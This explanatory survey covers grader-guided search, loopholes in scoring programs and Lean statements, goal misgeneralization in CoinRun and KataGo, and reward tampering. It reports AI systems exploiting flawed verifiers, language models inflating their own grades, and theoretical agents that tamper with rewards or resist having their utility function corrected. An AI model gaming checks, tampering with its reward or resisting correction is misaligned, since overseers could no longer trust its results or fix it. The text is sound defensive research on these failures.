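### How a process grader guides a search

A process grader, usually called a process reward model, can stop a bad solution early. It is trained on individual steps marked right or wrong. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) cites one trained on 800,000 steps labelled by people. A cheaper alternative, the outcome-supervised value model, estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. A program labels the training data for this model by sampling 50 or 100 solutions to each problem and comparing their final answers with the known one.

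Either network can guide a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step. With 64 candidates and 8 survivors, the search works like this:

1. The language model writes 64 possible first steps.
2. The grader scores them, and the program keeps the best 8.
3. The model writes 8 continuations of each, which makes 64 partial solutions of two steps.
4. The program repeats the scoring and pruning until the 8 surviving solutions are complete.
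5. It returns the one with the highest score.

If the search kept every candidate at every step, it would become best-of-n. Tree search can also return to a branch it left earlier, using the grader as MuZero uses its value network. Each new node requires the language model to write a passage of text, which takes far more compute than considering a move in chess.

Beam search can't recover once it has pruned every sound path. Suppose the model writes 16 continuations at each step and a grader scores them with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that sound continuations score 1 point higher than dead ends on average. If 8 of the 16 are sound, the top-scoring one is sound 88% of the time. If only one is sound, the figure drops to 26%, compared with 6% for a random choice. Even at 88% per step, a search that keeps a single path has a 27% chance of staying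 on a sound one for ten steps.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a general version of this result for graders with independent, normally distributed errors. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is sound, but also more likely that a dead end scores high by chance. The second effect can outweigh the first when the language model rarely writes a sound step, which is when a builder most wants the grader's help.

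### What happens as the search widens

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a verifier to choose among a language model's finished solutions to the school math problems in GSM8K. Accuracy rose as the verifier was given more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell, which they attributed to solutions that fooled the verifier. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) saw signs of a similar problem when they guided beam search with a verifier that scored individual steps. On easier problems, larger search budgets made the results worse. Some searches ended in repetitive, useless steps, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long.

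Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with simply drawing the same number of complete solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the solutions is correct. This table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for a language model with 7 billion parameters on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. A positive number means that beam search did better:

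| Problems | Process grader, 1 solution | Process grader, 32 solutions | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, after training only on levels 1 to 4 | +5.0 | −39.1 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Beam search did worse at 32 solutions even though it generated eight candidate steps for each one it kept. To find out why, the researchers completed each partial solution several times and counted it as sound if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the value model, the language model had written sound partial solutions, but the search had dropped them all. A lucky completion can make a bad partial solution look sound, so the true share may be lower.

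Coverage favours random sampling because it leaves out the step of finding the correct solution among the 32. It is the right measure when an exact checker makes the final choice, as in theorem proving. When a system relies on a grader to choose its one answer, coverage is only an upper limit on accuracy. The process grader also learned from noisy labels, and Yu and colleagues didn't test larger graders.

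Picking the survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to survive, made the search keep a sound path up to 11.8 percentage points more often. Another change, finishing each partial solution once and scoring the result, gained up to 6 points. The same grader was evidently better at judging complete solutions than partial ones.

Joo and Klabjan measured the accuracy of a single returned answer, using small language models and a process grader with 1.5 billion parameters. These are the results on 500 MATH problems:

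| Language model and candidates | Best-of-n | Beam search | Beam search with a similarity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Ordinary beam search did worse than best-of-n in nine of the 16 combinations of model, benchmark and budget, and better in five. Most of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but the results give little reason to score every step.

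The similarity penalty in the last column deals with errors that similar solutions share. If the grader overrates one line of argument, it will probably overrate its near-copies too, and they can fill the whole beam. The method therefore keeps the set of partial solutions that maximizes

Σᵢ sᵢ − B · √(Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of solution i, B sets the strength of the penalty, and Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of solutions i and j, from 0 to 1. With B = 1, two near-copies that each score 0.9 get 1.8 − 2 = −0.2. Two unrelated solutions that score 0.9 and 0.5 get 1.4 − 1.41 ≈ −0.01, so the method keeps the unrelated pair.

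Joo and Klabjan report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary beam search. Very low scores on the hardest benchmark inflate these figures. The average absolute gain over the 16 combinations is about 2 percentage points.

Language-model judges have a similar weakness. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several AI systems independently reviewed a mathematical proof and found no problems. GPT-5.6 Sol then began rewriting the proof for a formal checker, which exposed gaps in two of the cases within two days, and the same model repaired them.

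### Tests and scoring programs

A test suite runs the answer, so fluent wording can't raise the score. But it covers only the inputs somebody chose. A program that fails on 1% of inputs will pass 50 random tests about 60% of the time.

Searching harder against a learned grader can make the top-scoring answer worse. With a pass-or-fail check, drawing more answers doesn't change the chance that a returned answer is right, provided the draws are independent and the system returns any one that passes. If 5% of a model's answers are right and another 1% are wrong but pass, 83% of the passing answers are right. On a hard problem, perhaps only 0.1% are right while 1% still pass wrongly, so only 9% of the passing answers are right. With 16 draws, there is an 84% chance that none passes, and the system can report failure. With 1,000 draws, it almost always returns an answer, and the answer is usually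 wrong.

A search that learns from its scores is more likely to exploit a loophole in the verifier, because it can find one and then refine it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches this way. A language model rewrites programs, a scoring program rates what they produce, and the better programs become the starting point for the next round. When AlphaEvolve works on mathematics, each program is usually itself a search method with a fixed time limit, so one call to the language model can lead to millions of candidates.

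Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions. This happened, for example, when a scoring program checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points, or when it relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

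As an example of the first kind of loophole, suppose a function has to be zero or more everywhere between 0 and 1, and the program checks it only at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) passes because it is 0 at all of those points, but it falls to −1 between them. A grid ten times finer would catch it, but −sin²(1000πx) would pass that grid. Limiting how steep the function may be closes the loophole. If its steepness never exceeds L and the points are a distance h apart, a function that is at least Lh/2 at every point can't be negative between them.

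Georgiev and colleagues recommend carefully designed scoring programs and also used checks outside the search. For one family of problems, they scored each construction on many large prime numbers, so that a trick that worked for only one prime added little to the score. A second AI system, Deep Think, then derived a formula for the size of the construction, and the team compared it with the computed sizes. In one case, a third system formalized the proof. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for that system, and the team checked them by hand.

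They also found that a score that changes smoothly often guides the search better. For a problem about touching cylinders, a score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than a count of contacts. But nearly touching cylinders can do well on the smooth score and still fail the actual problem. A builder can search with the smooth score and check the final result against the exact condition.

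### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical statement and its proof are both code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. The kernel rejects invalid arguments, however clever, so a builder can search for proofs as hard as the budget allows.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system that searches for proofs using the proof checker Lean as its verifier. A language model writes part of a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again, for up to 3,000 sessions per problem. The system solved 9 of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

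Lean only reports whether a proof passes or fails, which doesn't help the system decide which unfinished proof to develop, so cheaper language models rank the unfinished proofs. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-ranked ones on a sample of failed problems, many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem. Others relied on published results that don't exist. Some of these might have passed as solutions if a language model had made the final decision, but Lean rejected them, so they only wasted computation. A basic version of the system without the rankings proved the same nine problems, though at a higher cost on the harder ones.

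#### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks the statement in the file, which may differ from the intended question. Erdős problem 125 is a documented case. The problem is whether the sums a + b have positive density among the whole numbers, where a uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4.

The formal version used natural density, the limit, as N grows, of the share of whole numbers up to N that are in the set. The share may never settle, in which case the limit doesn't exist. AlphaProof Nexus found a proof for this version, and the maintainers then changed the question to use lower density, which always exists. The system solved the corrected problem too, by showing that the lower density is zero.

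Sometimes the original question is misstated. Erdős problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b each exceed a fixed fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a multiple of log n. Read literally, this is trivial. If a = b = n, both products equal n!·n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than the required amount when n is large. The intended question also needs an upper limit on a + b. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the wording was still vague on January 4, 2026, when a user announced a proof by Aristotle, a system from Harmonic. Another run produced the formal proof that settled the problem on January 6.

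*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements in which maintainers have corrected 291 errors. Almost half of the errors misrepresented the source, for example by leaving out a condition. About a third came from details of Lean, where the natural numbers start at 0 and subtracting 5 from 3 within them gives 0. One definition required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, but Lean also counts the zero coefficients above the highest power. No polynomial fits that definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would be trivially true.

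In an audit of 100 statements from the collection, 14 didn't match their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Automated provers look for whatever is provable, so they tend to find the faulty statements first. When the maintainers inspect the provers' proofs and disproofs, they mainly find errors in the statements.

Even a correct statement may answer the wrong question. AlphaProof Nexus solved a problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that the question concerned complex-valued ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that Lean also can't check whether a result is new.

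A few technical loopholes also remain. Lean has a command, "sorry", that closes a goal without proving it, and a proof can add new axioms. A system might redefine a symbol so that the statement looks the same but is easier to prove. Lean's developers have fixed a flaw in its kernel that allowed an invalid proof.

### Choosing, hardening and auditing a checker

A planner should use the most exact checker available to accept answers, and use learned graders only to choose what to try next. Then a grader's mistake wastes time but can't cause a wrong answer to be accepted. The search can still fail if a grader prunes every sound path, because the exact checker then has nothing to accept. With a large budget and an exact checker, drawing many complete answers may work better than pruning partial ones.

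If the only checker is a learned grader, Yu and colleagues' results favour scoring whole solutions, and the builder should use labelled answers to choose n, as with any reward model. For questions with a single short answer, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that needs no grader. The system samples many solutions and returns the most common answer, which works if different lines of reasoning lead to the right answer and the model doesn't keep making the same mistake.

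To make a test suite harder to exploit, a builder should keep some tests out of the search and generate fresh inputs for the final check. The tests should run where the candidate program can't read or change them. The scoring program should reject malformed output, as the one in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) does. The builder should also use exact arithmetic to check any winning margin that could be a rounding error.

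For formal proofs, someone should write and lock the statement before the search begins. In the *Formal Conjectures* evaluations, a proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and separate programs called SafeVerify and Comparator guard against changes to the statement's meaning. A proof is especially good evidence when other people wrote the statement earlier. OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Its Lean proof uses the statement already in the public collection, with changes only to technical details such as notation.

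In an audit of the winning programs from full-size searches, the most useful number is the share that pass the hidden tests. If 100 programs pass the visible tests and 30 of them fail the hidden ones, at least 30% of the apparent successes are false.

Lean checks formal proofs, so the auditor can focus on the statement and its definitions. Tsoukalas and colleagues required their system to first prove a few small facts, such as the first terms of a number sequence, to check that the definition matched the source. The auditor can also look for an object that satisfies all the conditions, since a claim about all such objects is automatically true if none exist. A very short proof of a problem that has been open for decades is a good reason to read the statement again.

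## Checking what reward and value predictors have learned

A reward model or value function encodes its standard for a good outcome in a network's weights, so an auditor cannot read that standard directly, as they could read a Lean statement and compare it with the intended question. The auditor has to test which features of a situation raise the score, and some of those features may have little to do with the task.

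### How a planner ends up with the wrong goal

Suppose a game character earns 10 points for touching a coin, and the coin is beside the wall at the right-hand end of every training level. A reward model that predicts 10 points for touching the coin fits this data perfectly, but so does one that predicts 10 points for reaching the wall. If training produces the second model and a new level has the coin halfway along, the planner will find a route to the wall, predict a reward of 10 and earn nothing.

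This is goal misgeneralization: the system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training and departs from it elsewhere. The search itself works correctly, and a larger search would only find a safer route to the wall. Random error and a badly specified reward can also lead to low true return, but they leave different traces:

| | Random error | Goal misgeneralization | Badly specified reward |
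|---|---|---|---|
| Does the training reward match the designer's intention? | yes | yes | no |
| What does the evaluator misjudge? | scattered plans | every plan with the misleading feature | possibly nothing, by its own training reward |
| How does the executed plan do on the training reward? | below the prediction | badly | well |
| Does more data of the same kind help? | yes | no | no |

Averaging several copies of a reward model also reduces random error, but if all the copies trained on the same levels, they may all have learned to respond to the wall. Goal misgeneralization can do damage even when the planner compares only a few plans. In the earlier example of a rare flaw, a planner with four candidates almost never encountered the flaw. But a reward model that responds to the wall misjudges ordinary plans, so it misleads a small search too.

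### CoinRun and the mazes

The coin example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO on randomly generated levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The coin still had some influence, since the agents missed it somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

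In a maze game, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. In the test, it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the cheese was instead placed at random in a region near the corner during training, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

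A third game gave a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. A value function could easily learn this kind of goal, because it assigns value to useful intermediate steps, and in training every key was useful.

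#### The critic and the actor learned different things

These agents were trained policies rather than planners, but PPO also trains a critic, and many planners use a value function of this kind. Langosco and colleagues therefore also tested the CoinRun critic by comparing its output on 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

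They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. Instead, the actor ran through the wall all 114 times that it got that far. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

A planner that scored its plans with this critic would probably stop at the wall, even if the system's own policy would keep running. An auditor who watched only the policy could therefore be wrong about what the planner would do.

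#### Later work

Langosco and colleagues fixed the problem with more varied training levels, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that the variety need not cover every case. In its version of CoinRun, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The maze result shows that a little variety isn't always enough. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the right goal by continuing to learn on levels with misplaced coins, without any information about reward there. Both methods need levels where the coin is away from the wall, so someone has to notice the correlation or collect data from the new setting.

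### Reward models that learn from preferences

A reward model trained on preferences between pairs of examples can learn the wrong feature in the same way. Bakshi and Bose note that reward models for robots can pick up spurious features, which accompany people's choices but aren't the reason for them.

Suppose labellers choose the more accurate of two answers in 1,000 pairs, and the more accurate answer is also the longer one in 900 of them. A reward model that only measures length would agree with the labellers on 90% of these pairs, and on about 90% of held-out pairs with the same correlation. Best-of-16 sampling with this reward model would return the longest of the 16 answers.

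The length model is always wrong on the 10% of held-out pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter. A developer can therefore measure accuracy separately on the pairs where a suspected feature and the label disagree, without labelling more data. Pairs of this kind revealed that Robometer, the robot reward model, barely beat chance when the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer.

### How well MuZero's model judges unfamiliar plans

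A planner's reward predictions also depend on the situations its training data covers. MuZero collects that data by playing, so its model is trained mostly on the results of moves MuZero already tends to choose. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how well the model predicts reward for other moves.

They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on the landing game Lunar Lander and 20 on Atari Breakout. From a given state, they took a sequence of h actions in the real environment and in the model, and measured

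error = | Σₖ γᵏ rₖ − Σₖ γᵏ uₖ |

where r is the real reward at each step, u is the predicted one and k runs from 0 to h − 1. The value network plays no part in this measure, so it tests only the model's predictions of reward along a plan.

For plans that MuZero itself would follow, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps that the model was trained on. He and colleagues also tested every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose.

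They also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate on the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later. A planner can't reliably find a better plan if its model doesn't predict that the plan is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few to show a difference in reward.

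#### What this does to planning

He and colleagues then let the agents search with the learned model and with the true simulator. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value network with random play inside the model. They also ran a "free search", in which the policy network no longer steered the search towards the actions it rated most probable.

With the learned model, free search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than with the true simulator, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy network guided the search, planning with the learned model beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the simulator did. In Breakout, it never beat the policy alone.

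The policy network therefore seems both to save time and to keep the search among actions for which the model's predictions are fairly accurate. The agents Hamrick and colleagues tested normally searched with its guidance, which may explain why giving MuZero the true simulator helped so little.

With the value network back in place, MuZero's planning beat the policy alone throughout training in all three games, so the experiment doesn't show that planning is useless in MuZero. The games were small and deterministic, and He and colleagues warn that world models with other training objectives may behave differently. But a builder who removes the policy network's guidance to get more original plans should expect less accurate predictions.

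### Does more search correct a wrong value function?

Go is a cleaner test because the search uses the exact rules, so the world model can't be wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an adversary trained only to beat KataGo, the superhuman open-source program. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and, during its own search, queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, without needing access to the weights.

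The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then blocked this strategy with a rule about passing and trained a second adversary, which took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The second adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs.

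For most of a game it lost this way, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was typically above 99%, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

#### A rule of thumb that fails for rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers an explanation in Go Magic's March 2026 interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones usually survives if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. Players use a quick rule to tell a real eye from a false one, based on who controls the points at its corners. The rule works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself.

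Wu thinks the network relies on patterns of this kind, but says nobody is entirely sure why networks make the mistake. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so training seldom corrected the error. As with the CoinRun critic, a feature that predicted success in training stopped doing so in an unfamiliar case.

#### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

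- **Training on ring positions.** Since December 2022, KataGo's developers had started a small share of its training games from positions with rings.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.
- **A different architecture.** They trained a new Go program on a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which mostly combines neighbouring points.

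Each defence was tested against a freshly trained adversary. This table gives the results for ring attacks, including some figures for the December 2023 network from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Search is in visits per move, or positions added to the search tree:

| Network under attack | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
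| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the final round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The table shows how much search helps against a fixed adversary, but it doesn't rank the defences, because the adversaries differ between networks. For the undefended network, searching about 2,400 times as much raised KataGo's win rate from 3% to 28%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The figures for a million and 10 million visits come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

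Eight times as much search almost eliminated the losses to the separately trained adversary. Search seems to help less the further ahead the error reaches. Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became less effective with more search. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that this blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search can overcome it more easily than the blind spot involving a ring.

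#### Since 2024

Training a network against known attacks defends it well against those attacks but not against newly trained ones. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer and convolutional layers in one network. In games that began from ring positions, the original adversary beat this network 24% of the time and a purely convolutional network 70% of the time. They didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, though newly trained adversaries had defeated all three earlier defences.

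In the 2026 interview, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the problem positions correctly, thanks to more training examples. But rings can differ in size, in their eyes and in the groups around them, and Wu expects that the network still misjudges some combinations. Wu calls the underlying research problem "still unsolved".

### Checks on a learned evaluator

#### Break the training correlation

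The most direct check is to change one feature of a situation and see how the score changes. Langosco and colleagues removed the coin and found that the critic's value hardly changed. KataGo's developer changed the repetition rule in positions where that rule decides the game, and the network's predictions stayed the same. To check a chatbot's reward model, a tester can add empty sentences to an accurate answer, or introduce an error without changing the answer's length.

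This check takes little compute because the tester doesn't need to run the planner. But it finds only the correlations that someone thought to test. For example, moving the coin would not have revealed whether an agent follows colour or shape. An edit may also make the input so unusual that the score changes for an unrelated reason, so the tester should compare several ways of making the same edit.

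A trained adversary can find correlations that nobody thought of. Ordinary matches are a poor substitute. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although this result rests on one training run per program.

An adversary's failure to beat an agent is only weak evidence that the agent is robust. In the nine-round experiment, some versions of KataGo looked robust because the adversaries trained against them did badly. The final adversary beat all of these versions, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training.

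#### Compare the reward head with the value head

When a system predicts both reward and value, a tester can compare the two predictions at the same states. The value should equal the reward for the next step if the game character stands at the wall, there is no coin, and the level ends on that step. If the reward head predicts 0 and the value head predicts 9, the value head has probably learned to respond to the wall.

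Agreement between the reward and value heads is weaker evidence, because both may have learned the same wrong feature from the same data. In Dreamer, the critic learns from the reward head's predictions, so it tends to learn their errors too. Disagreement can be harmless earlier in a level, because the value function estimates the return of a particular policy. If that policy runs past coins, a low value next to a coin may be correct. This check can't be used on programs such as AlphaZero, which have no reward head.

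#### Compare short and long lookahead

Planners such as MuZero and TD-MPC2 estimate a return from the predicted rewards along a path and the value at its end. A tester can compare estimates from the same state using different numbers of steps, k, where k = 0 uses the value alone. If the predictions are right and the actions come from the policy that the value function describes, the estimates should be about the same on average for every k. For example, estimates of 9.5 at k = 0, 9.4 at k = 5 and 0.3 at k = 20 suggest that the value function fails to account for something between 5 and 20 steps away. In Go, the tester can compare the estimated winning chance after 1, 100 and 10,000 search visits and look for positions where it changes sharply.

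This check can miss an error that affects the whole line of play. If the evaluator misjudges a ring of stones, searches that stop before the capture repeat the error at every depth, so their estimates agree. When the agent uses a learned world model, a disagreement may come from the model instead of the evaluator, since predictions like MuZero's get worse over longer horizons. Running the plan in a simulator or the real environment shows which of the two is wrong. Logs of ordinary play can also reveal positions that the evaluator misjudged, because its predicted value later collapses suddenly, as it did in KataGo's lost games.

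For small problems, a tester can replace long lookahead with an exact solution. Husna and Müller (2025) compare KataGo, with and without search, to an exact solver on endgame puzzles. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero to exact solutions for Connect Four and Chomp, and finds that it could play strongly without regularly finding the perfect move. Exact solutions exist only for small games and late positions, so these tests may miss the situations in which the evaluator fails.

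#### Look inside the predictor

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image where small changes most affect a network's output. In CoinRun, the critic's maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The maps were right about the wall, but someone who saw only the maps might have concluded that the coin mattered too. Removing the coin made no discernible difference.

Comparing a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, can show where an error arises. The researchers who attacked KataGo compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. This method helps in studying a known failure, but the researchers already had to know about the ring to choose the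 positions.

A probe is a small network trained to predict a particular fact from the activations of a frozen network. Ju and colleagues used probes to test whether their Go networks encoded who wins a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board. The probe was right on 59% of ladders with the convolutional network and on 80% with the mixed one. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the network, but the value head may not use it. A tester can check by editing the position so that the chase ends differently and seeing whether the predicted value changes.

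## Choosing which reward function scores the plan

As the loose drawer sensor example showed, a planner that predicts its reward perfectly may still choose to tamper with whatever produces it. If a program on a nearby computer calculates the reward, a plan that rewrites the program to output the maximum at every step gets the top score.

The usual remedy is a small change to the score. Let Θₜ stand for the settings of the reward function at step t, and R(s; Θ) for the reward that a function with settings Θ gives to state s. A planner that predicts its future signal scores a plan made at step t by

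R(sₜ₊₁; Θₜ₊₁) + R(sₜ₊₂; Θₜ₊₂) + …

Current-reward optimization scores it by

R(sₜ₊₁; Θₜ) + R(sₜ₊₂; Θₜ) + …

The second sum scores every predicted state with the current reward function, so rewriting that function no longer raises the score. A plan can still raise the score by giving the function's sensors misleading input, and the current function may be wrong.

### When tampering pays

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents patterned on AIXI that can use a "delusion box". The box lets an agent alter its observations, including its reward, before it receives them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and P is the probability the agent gives to the box being real. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step, since a real box can pay 1 every time. Ignoring it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), where r is the average honest reward if the box exists.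 The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

P > 1 / (2 − r)

With a reward of 0.5 for honest work, the agent has to be 67% sure of the box before it tampers, and with 0.9 it has to be 91% sure. A higher reward for honest work delays tampering but doesn't prevent it, because exploration can bring P close to 1.

Agents that pursue a goal or try to predict accurately also use the box, because their aims depend only on what they observe. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use it constantly, because the box hides the world it is trying to learn about. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's own code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because its reward stays at the maximum for as long as its program runs. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally, without full proofs.

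*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests a simple case with real models. "Wireheading" is an older name for this kind of tampering, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Africa and Ting trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade served as the reward on a summarization task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. Models rewarded by an outside measure reached about 0.20 on both reward and quality. Models overrated their summaries by 0.92 when their grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 when their grades had no effect on it, so part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence.

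These models were trained with REINFORCE, so they didn't plan. A best-of-n system would have the same weakness if its evaluator read a grade written in the answer, and the system could exploit that weakness without training.

### Scoring with the present function

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should evaluate predicted futures with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome or history, instead of predicting the reward it will receive. *Embedded Agency* contrasts this with attempts to block tampering one route at a time, which a reward-predicting agent keeps working against. Dewey's design gives the agent no reason to look for ways to tamper.

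Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. They describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three ways to score that command:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have then.
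- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function but doesn't take into account that the command will change its later moves.
- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function and predicts its later moves correctly.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and honest play earns 0.6 per step on average, for a discounted total of 60. The hedonistic agent scores the command at 100, the highest possible value, and types it. The realistic agent predicts that its later self, satisfied with any move, would earn perhaps 0.1 per step under the present reward function, so it scores the command at 10 and plays chess.

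The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself because it predicts that it will go on playing well either way, so it might type the command, or damage its own hardware, by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent's changes to itself never reduce its performance as measured by its original utility function. The proof does not cover hacking the chessboard program so that it reports wins.

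The realistic agent also resists correction. If its designers got the utility function wrong and try to replace it, the agent judges the replacement harmful by its current one. An agent that learns its utility function may prefer to stop learning, and it may also switch off exploration that lowers its expected score.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyse these cases in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using causal influence diagrams, which are charts with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward it optimizes. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the agent has a reason.

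A planner that predicts its future signal has this path:

action 1 → reward function at step 2 → reward at step 2

Current-reward optimization removes it, because the function that scores the plan was already in place before the action. One longer path can remain:

action 1 → reward function at step 2 → action 2 → state at step 3 → reward at step 3

The later reward function no longer affects the score directly, but it does affect the agent's future actions. The paper's term for this mismatch between present and future aims is time inconsistency (TI). "TI-considering" planners take it into account, while "TI-ignoring" planners score plans as if the present function would guide all their later actions. Here they are called the foreseeing planner and the change-ignoring planner, respectively.

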